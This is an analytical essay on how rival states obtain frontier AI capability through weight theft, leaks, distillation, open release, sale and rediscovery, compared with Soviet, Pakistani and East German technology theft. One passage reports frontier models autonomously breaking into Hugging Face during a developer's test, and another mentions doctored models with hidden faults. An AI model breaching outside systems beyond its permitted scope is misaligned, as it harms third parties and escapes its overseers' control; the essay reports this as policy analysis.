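The organisations that use a model have seemed the hardest part of AI capability to copy, because so much of what makes them work exists only in people and habits, where a spy cannot photograph it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions able to manage a large construction project, alongside uranium and physicists, among the things a country needs for a nuclear weapon.

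Lohn's testimony suggests that this protection is weakening. AI systems are more useful when they have plenty of information, so companies and governments are recording their own ways of working in machine-readable form. Lohn's example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Someone who stole the designs for a lithography machine would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience, which until now has existed in the minds of engineering teams. As firms hand more work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, they write down more of that experience where a hacker could copy it. Lohn also describes software that stores every conversation a user has with an AI system, word for word, so that the system can consult it later.

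Lohn offers this as a warning and gives no case of a thief rebuilding an organisation from such records. The nuclear laboratories' experience gives reason for doubt, because they documented their work for decades and the documents were still never exact enough for someone else to repeat it without help.

But the engineers of the 1940s had to read stolen documents themselves, while C's engineers could give an AI model a whole archive of A's maintenance records and ask it what to do when a particular fault appears. Even incomplete records could save months of trial and error. Where AI agents already do the work, much of the workforce consists of model weights, the agents' instructions and their stored notes. C could copy all three, but it would still need a lithography machine.

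## Theft, leaks, distillation, open release and sale

State C can get a better AI model without breaking into anything. Its engineers can train their own model on the answers of A's model, download one that a developer has published, buy one, use material that someone else has leaked, or work out for themselves how to build one. These routes differ in what C gets and in whether A can undo the transfer. In the table, "hosted access" means the customer uses a model that stays on the developer's computers.

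| Route | What the new holder gets | How fast | Can the developer take it back? | Cases known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The complete weights, if the thief reaches them | Hours or days to copy, perhaps after months of preparation | No | None confirmed for a finished frontier model |
| Leak | Whatever got out, which may be weights, code or only access | Days | Only access | Meta's LLaMA (2023), a Mistral model (2024) |
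| Distillation | A different model with some of the same skills | Weeks or months | No, but it can close the accounts | Several campaigns that American companies attribute to Chinese ones |
| Open release | The complete weights, often with a technical report | Hours | No | Nearly all leading Chinese models |
| Sale of weights | The complete weights, under a contract | On delivery | Only if the buyer honours the contract | Some business and government customers |
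| Hosted access | Answers, but no weights | Minutes | Yes, at any time | Most leading American models |
| Independent rediscovery | Its own model and the knowledge of how to build the next | Months or more | No | Probably DeepSeek's R1 (2025) |

### Stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. The closest case since then came in October 2026, when criminals twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks confirmed in November that the first intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The secrets are digital keys that let a person or program use a service. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026),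 a Chinese news report, describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights.

Outsiders have reached some company's weights, but nobody has publicly identified the models. Customers mostly use Fireworks to run and adapt open-weight models, so the originals were probably available for download anyway. The intruders also seem to have been looking for access keys rather than weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. According to 杨, the group wanted the keys because it could resell them to people who would then use AI models at the victims' expense.

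No company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because companies may discover an intrusion late and then keep it quiet. In early 2023, an intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where its staff discussed their work. The intruder is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion that spring. The public learned of it more than a year later from the *New York Times*, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

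### RAND's five security levels

How likely a theft is to succeed depends on who attempts it. RAND's 2024 study of weight security defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop. It describes the boundaries between attackers as rough thresholds on a continuous scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

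| Level | Attacker the defences could probably stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional working alone | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | About 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on an ordinary operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
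| 5 | One of the most capable states, for which the theft is a top priority | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that AI companies could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. A company at level 4 would keep out most of the world's intelligence services most of the time. It could still lose its weights to one of the few states capable of the largest operations, which also tend to have the most chips to run a stolen model on.

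A billion dollars is more than it costs to train most of today's models. A state would spend that much on a theft only if it could not train such a model at any price, for example because it lacked the chips, or if it expected to keep its access and steal several models.

RAND's scale rates attackers by headcount and budget, but AI has begun to change how much each person can do. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during an internal test. ORF Middle East calls this the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company's defences during a developer's own evaluation. DW quotes Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, as finding it "quite mind-blowing" that the models did this autonomously. If models can do the work of skilled intruders, ten people with enough chips may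 soon manage what RAND expected of a hundred. Defenders can use the same models, so the change does not necessarily help attackers more than defenders. Even so, a defence that was strong enough for level 4 in 2024 may no longer meet that standard.

### Employees and spies

The theft that American prosecutors have proved in court involved documents. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Splice Today reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure, including the architecture of its own AI chips, for companies linked to the Chinese state. The FBI called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage in the United States. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* covers Senate testimony in which a former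 CIA officer described a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and then built a company with them.

Ding's documents could have helped whoever obtained them build data centres for several generations of models. An engineer who moves with such documents can also explain what they leave out.

Former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that foreign services now want more than this. Frank Cilluffo, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, said that anyone running China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had taken staff and money from it after 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds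 that the White House has told the security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one for quantum computing. These warnings describe what foreign services want, and the people making them favour a larger counterintelligence effort.

Ten weeks later, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. He has not been convicted. The complaint gives no details of what he wanted to do with the recordings, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, and that it had used its own models to help trace the device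 to him.

A recorder in a meeting room might be a good way to learn which of a company's experiments have failed and what the company will try next, though it would be of little use for obtaining two terabytes of model weights.

By November, the largest companies were protecting themselves from their own staff and visitors as well as from hackers. According to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. Anthropic has recruited intelligence officers to watch for risks among its employees. In its IPO filing, Anthropic stated that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that hostile states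 or competitors might pressure staff after they joined.

### Leaks

At least one leading model's weights have leaked. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them. Within a month, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions.

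RAND counts LLaMA among the most capable models of its time, calls its leak irreversible, and says there was "arguably" a second such case. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and one of them passed the file on.

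The two best-known leaks of 2026 involved Anthropic, and there is no sign that either released any weights. In the first, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, sends requests to a model on Anthropic's computers and carries out the model's instructions, such as editing a file. Competitors could see from the code how Anthropic's engineers get a model to work through a long programming task. They gained practical algorithmic knowledge that Anthropic cannot take back, but they still had to supply a model.

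In the second case, outsiders gained only access to the model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to a group of testers because it considered the model too dangerous to release. A handful of people in a private online chat group began using it the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that they succeeded partly because one of them worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

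Anthropic could end this access once it found out, and the group would keep only the answers it had saved. But a state with a few weeks of undetected access to a model that can find software flaws could learn about flaws it can use for years.

### How distillation works

Distillation began as a routine way to save money. A developer has a large model answer many questions and then trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model learns much of the larger one's skill and costs less to run. The method also works when the two models belong to different companies. Engineers in C can pay for access to A's model, save its answers and use them to post-train their own.

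C's engineers do not get a copy of the original model. The new model has its own architecture and weights, and it learns mainly the skills the engineers thought to ask about. They also see only what A's company shows its customers. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models since 2024, partly so that competitors could not train on it. Without the reasoning, C's engineers have the solution to a hard problem but not the steps that led to it, which are more useful for training.

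Anthropic published the most detailed figures in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A rough calculation helps to put these numbers in proportion. If an exchange contained 2,000 tokens on average, the whole haul was:

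16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

Developers pre-train large models on more than ten trillion tokens, over 300 times as many as the answers contained. The answers could not have replaced pre-training, so the Chinese companies still had to build a capable base model. Post-training uses far less material and its quality matters much more, so 32 billion tokens of good answers could make a real difference. DeepSeek's share would be only about 300 million tokens, enough to improve particular skills but hardly enough to transfer a model's general ability.

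### Accusations and replies

OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood cites a memo in which OpenAI alleges that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American capabilities. Mahmood argues that the companies could produce near-frontier models this way without paying for costly innovation.

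In an April White House memorandum, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign actors, mainly in China, were extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

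The Chinese government denies that its companies are stealing American technology. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but only by contract. The American complaint about false accounts is stronger, because a company would not need them for a use that the seller allowed.

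An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. All three sources have an interest in the answer, because the official's view justifies restrictions and theirs gives Chinese engineers more credit.

There is some evidence on each side. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, the stage where distilled answers are most useful. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. Imitation would produce this gap if the imitators asked mostly about skills that public benchmarks test, but so would tuning models directly to those benchmarks.

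But Moonshot designed an architecture for Kimi K3 that nobody could have obtained by asking Claude questions, and it published a long account of the model's training. Distillation probably shortens the lag of companies that are already good at building models. It would do much less for a state without its own base model, engineers and chips. If distillation were the main explanation for China's position, other countries with internet access should have been able to do the same.

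American companies can respond by closing suspicious accounts, showing less of a model's reasoning and warning one another about suspects. None of these steps removes what a model trained on their outputs has already learned. Showing less reasoning also makes a model less useful to legitimate customers, who are less able to check its work.

### Open release

An open release gives C and everyone else the complete weights file within hours, without anyone breaking a law or contract. The developer then has no say in how they use it. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. When the non-profit SaferAI evaluated it, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

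American companies, by contrast, restrict their most capable models for hacking to a few hundred approved organisations, according to ORF Middle East. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that these restrictions no longer achieve much because freely available models have caught up. That June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a warning, which Uren reads as a sign that they no longer expect to keep these abilities from hostile actors.

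Tests since then suggest that Uren was early. British and American government evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills after its release in July. Aspen Digital reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the newest frontier models. The security company XBOW had said that GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos but would have been if released six months earlier. On this evidence, restricting access to a model delays the spread of its abilities by several months. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it to repair the flaws that the restricted model finds.

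### Selling a copy or selling access

A government that buys a copy of the weights gets much the same thing as a thief would, plus a manual and technical support. If it buys hosted access instead, it can use a better model sooner and doesn't need its own data centre, but it depends on the seller.

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models from foreign users, which showed how quickly hosted access can end. DW reports that the government was concerned that hackers and other criminals might misuse the models. The customers had done nothing wrong, and their contracts did not help them. Hosted access also lets the seller see what the buyer is interested in. A defence ministry that sends its questions to a foreign company's computers may reveal which weapons, ports or people it is studying.

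A seller of model weights keeps some influence over the buyer because it can refuse to deliver the next version, and the old one will gradually fall behind. But it cannot make the buyer delete the weights it already has, and it has to trust everyone on the buyer's side who can access them. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model.

Companies have looked for arrangements in between. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models on machines that a government can keep in its own building, disconnected from the internet. The customer's questions then stay in the building, and the seller cannot immediately switch the service off from abroad. But the machines have to prevent the customer from reading the weights even though the customer physically possesses the machines. It is reasonable to expect their protections to hold against a business. A state with a good intelligence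 service and plenty of time might extract the weights, so a cautious seller would treat delivery to a potential rival as a transfer of the weights.

### How far the followers lag

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

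For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index, on 20 April 2026. The leading closed models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had reached the frontier of mid-November 2025, so open-weight models were about five months behind when it came out.

Epoch AI's average is lower partly because it uses a looser test for catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated its index many times with randomly resampled data. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these trials. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

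The true lag is probably longer. Open models have weaker results on private tests, and Epoch AI points out that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models and that the index can include only models with enough public scores. Someone who stole an unreleased model might therefore gain a lead of more than four or six months over someone who downloaded the best open one.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills alone and got a similar result. On narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to work through a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI found for open-weight models released between January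 and September 2025. In October 2026, it was estimated at six to seven months.

The difference between AISI's two tests matters for states because an operation against a defended network is a long task. C's government may overestimate what its downloaded model can do in practice if it relies on a short benchmark.

Epoch AI calculated that China has lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this is largely the gap between open and closed models, measured over a longer period. The average includes the early years, when Chinese companies were further behind, and covers models only up to December 2025, so it does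 not show that China was still seven months behind in late 2026, when Raschka's comparison of benchmark scores put the lag at about three months.

None of these measurements can show how the followers caught up. The abilities of a model that arrives four months late may come from distillation, published research, hired engineers or its developers' own ideas, and usually come from several of these.

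### Independent rediscovery

In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same, published its weights and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek's engineers had given a base model mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it when the final answer was right. The model learned to write out longer and better chains of reasoning because these led to more rewards.

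OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. When the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's work, the company replied that its R1 model had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, although the text it had collected from the web might have included some of their answers. Other developers soon obtained good results with the published method, which makes it likely that DeepSeek had discovered it. Training text now almost always includes text written by other models, so a developer may benefit from distillation unintentionally.

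DeepSeek had one large advantage over OpenAI because it knew from o1 that such a model could be built. OpenAI had to try approaches that might all have failed, while its competitors could concentrate on the few that were likely to reproduce what they had seen o1 do. A company can't prevent competitors from gaining this advantage by hiding its weights, code and documents, because selling a product reveals that it works.

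Following the leading developers also takes less computation than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a company in Beijing, trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly three and a half times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 at its release. In less than three years, better methods had more than made up for the smaller amount of computation, and Moonshot had obtained those methods by one route or another.

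Unlike a thief, a developer who rediscovers a method also learns how to improve on it. A's government can slow such a developer by restricting chip sales, since experiments need computation. But better security at A's companies would do little to prevent rediscovery, because C's engineers would not need to take anything from those companies.

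## What earlier thefts of technology did for states

Governments have stolen foreign technology for centuries, and in a few cases historians and economists have estimated what the thief gained. Nobody has confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier AI model, so these estimates are the best available guide to what such a theft might achieve. The comparison is imperfect because nearly all the earlier thieves took instructions and then had to build the technology themselves. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished model, but still needs the means to run it and people who can use it.

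### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1941, a committee of British physicists reported in secret that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The report reached Moscow by October, but the Soviet government did nothing for almost a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the report was a trap. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives this account in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018.

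Better information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, Fuchs explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until a chain reaction starts. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions, and reported that plutonium atoms split on their own often enough to spoil a simpler design. Soviet physicists could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. They copied the American design for their first bomb.

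Producing the plutonium was harder. When Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority in August 1945, his government did not know where it would find enough uranium. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, who directed the project, thought it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it. Faults shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947, but the first test took place in August 1949.

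Holloway's book estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, said espionage saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Some of the witnesses had reputations to defend. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the scientists published the secret record to prove them wrong. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), questions whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received, though he accepts that the information spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

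The Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry before it could find out whether Fuchs's bomb design worked, whereas C's engineers could run a stolen AI model and test it the day they got it. It would be harder for them to rule out that A's company had planted a doctored model with hidden faults.

Stolen plans can also be wrong. In 1948, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be a dead end for both countries. One group of Soviet physicists received it, but Andrei Sakharov's group did not, and the Soviet Union tested Sakharov's design first, in 1953.

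Holloway thinks that the Soviet Union could use the intelligence because its physicists were already so good. In 1941, before the German invasion, two of them had calculated that about ten kilograms of the right isotope of uranium would be enough for a bomb. Espionage sped up work that the country could have done by itself. The Soviet case is a fair precedent for a Chinese theft from an American AI company, but a poor one for a theft by a state without AI developers of its own.

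### One theft, several buyers

Pakistan started much further behind. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the rare kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Urenco did this with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. In late 1974 Khan got the job of translating documents about two advanced German centrifuges, and had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

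Laufer considers the suppliers even more important than the technical knowledge, because Pakistan could buy parts that it could not make. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return. It had enough enriched uranium for a weapon in the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. It did not test a bomb until 1998, but the timing was political as well as technical, since India had tested its own bombs two weeks earlier.

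Khan then turned his buying network into a selling one. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services had been watching him for years but missed the change. Pakistan was moving to a faster centrifuge, so he had old parts to spare. By 1995 he had reportedly shipped more than 2,000 components and assemblies to Iran. Starting in 1997, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It later received plans for a bomb, and reportedly paid over $100 million in all. North Korea probably received centrifuges too.

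A state that steals an AI model could likewise sell copies to several others, and could keep the best version for itself by selling only older ones. It would not need a factory to make the copies. Khan's network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, which gave other governments a chance to intervene. In October 2003, they stopped a German ship, the *BBC China*, on its way to Libya with components for 1,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* ranks this among the most consequential seizures of its kind. Navies cannot intercept a file this way, and a buyer could resell it as easily as the thief could.

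Scholars disagree about how much Khan's customers needed him. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help, citing the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran was unlikely to have succeeded without Khan's network. Both could be partly right. An American contractor's study published by the National Security Archive concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

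Libya bought more finished equipment than the others, so its purchase most resembles the theft of a working AI model. An expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* described the purchase as almost "turn-key" enrichment systems. Yet Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 without enriching any uranium for a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions held it back. Libya was also still waiting for most of its order, which included parts for 10,000 of the faster centrifuges at about 100 parts each. A state that bought model weights would not have to wait for a million parts, but weak institutions could still hold it back.

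### Twenty years of East German spying

We cannot tell directly from a single weapons programme what would have happened without the theft. The East German secret police, the Stasi, stole information from most branches of West German industry, and its catalogue of that information survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares branches on which the spies sent a lot of information with those on which they sent little.

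In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the catalogue. It has 189,725 entries, each with a date, a source and keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". The two economists took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of the items that they could place concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They then measured how productive each sector was in both countries, using a standard equation:

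Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is a sector's output, K its machines and buildings, and L its workers. A, called total factor productivity, accounts for the output that K and L do not explain. If an East German factory has the same equipment and workforce as a West German one but makes half as much, its A is half as large. The economists tested whether East Germany closed more of its gap in A with West Germany in sectors where more stolen information had recently arrived.

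This pattern could also have arisen if the Stasi sent its spies to sectors where East German industry was about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the calculation using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original one. They also looked for an effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's material, and found none.

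The published study estimates that, without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the East had reached 40 percent of the West's level with its spies, it would have reached only about 35 percent without them. Relatively few high-quality pieces of intelligence produced most of the gain, which was largest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West's level. A small AI developer could draw the same lesson from this as from the Soviet bomb, that stolen knowledge most helps those who could nearly have developed the technology themselves.

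The Stasi's spying also gave East Germany's own researchers less reason to do research. The 2017 version finds that espionage tended to displace their work, at least as measured by patent applications. Patents may exaggerate the effect, because a company can hardly patent a design it has copied. But the one-megabit memory chip fits the finding. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and both arrived in 1988. East Germany presented its own chip that September but never mass-produced it.

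The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a company's own research also teaches it to understand research done by others. If so, a state that replaces research with theft gradually becomes worse at using what it steals. C could make this mistake if its agents kept stealing A's latest model. Its own developers would have little to do, and if A then fixed its security, few of them could take over the research, although the stolen model could help them.

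For AI, the modest size of the gain may be the more important result. East Germany spied for twenty years with almost 3,000 informants and remained far behind. It relied on spies partly because, like China today, it was under a Western embargo on advanced technology. Still, average productivity across whole industries would not reveal the effect of a single very important theft, such as the theft of information about a weapon's weak point.

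### Battleships and stealth fighters

The Soviet Union and Pakistan copied machines from the 1940s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that leading weapons have since become so complex that they are much harder to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

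Complexity matters because parts that work separately may not work together. Among n parts, the number of pairs is:

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

For 300 parts, this gives 44,850 pairs, and for 300,000 parts about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but the number of possible conflicts still grows much faster than the number of parts. Mauro Gilli gives examples in the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019). A slight variation in the diameter of an engine's cooling holes can be catastrophic, and a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs often leave out such details or are out of date.

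Gilli and Gilli compare the imitation of a battleship with that of a stealth fighter. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, in 1906, and Germany commissioned its first comparable ship three years later. Japan, whose fleet in 1905 consisted mostly of British-built warships, had two warships by 1913 that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, even though China benefited from foreign investment, trade and a large espionage campaign. Even then, Gilli and Gilli did not consider it the F-22's equal. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

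The comparison does not isolate complexity as the cause, because Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial country that already built its own battleships, while China in the 1990s was poor and had little experience with modern fighters. China has also made progress since the article appeared. By 2025, outside analysts estimated that it had built about 300 J-20s, the newer ones with Chinese engines, while the United States had stopped at fewer than 200 F-22s. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) found that the Chinese armed forces spend their technical effort mainly on inventions from elsewhere, which suggests that they gain more from imitation than the comparison implies.

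The argument about complexity seems sound for the most advanced aircraft and submarines, but it does not cover some simpler weapons that can change a war. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because reliable drones were hard to develop. Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were using enormous numbers of cheap drones, many built from commercial parts.

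An AI model is complex too, but whoever copies the file gets a finished model. C's engineers would still face the difficulties Gilli and Gilli describe if they tried to fit the model into an air defence system, where it has to work with C's own radars, radios and missiles. They would face far fewer of them if they used it to write software or search for flaws in A's networks.

### Absorption capacity

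In 1962 a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published a way to calculate how objects scatter radio waves. Soviet aircraft designers made little use of it, but American engineers applied it to the first stealth aircraft, the F-117. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999, and Russian and Chinese specialists examined the wreck. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the United States still had no rival in stealth twenty years later. All three countries had access to the theory, but they differed in absorption capacity, a state's ability to use acquired technology given its skills, organisations and industry.

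Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), attributes this capacity in armed forces to money and organisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, because a navy has to buy the ship and its aircraft, and officers who spent their careers on battleships have to accept that pilots will now win the battles. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, partly because it did not fit how they already fought.

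Horowitz also wrote that it is not difficult to copy specific technologies, which Gilli and Gilli quote as an example of the view they reject. The evidence on jet engines supports Gilli and Gilli. But Horowitz is plainly right that AI weights are not difficult to copy, and that makes the organisation of C's armed forces more important. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports that researchers at a US Air Force research institute think Chinese analysts concentrate too much on stealth technology, and that American success has depended on combining it with other aircraft and tactics. The institute is not a neutral judge, but an army that received a stolen model could make the same mistake.

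Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country gains most from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them widely, even if other countries lead in inventing them. Spreading them takes many ordinary engineers, and schools to train them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools through American industries.

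On this view, C would gain little at first from copying A's best model unless many of C's firms and offices could use it, and the full effect would take decades. But AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, because it runs on computers and networks people already have and can explain to users how to use it. Ding's theory also concerns long-term economic growth, and a small team using a stolen model to attack power stations does not need a large national workforce of engineers.

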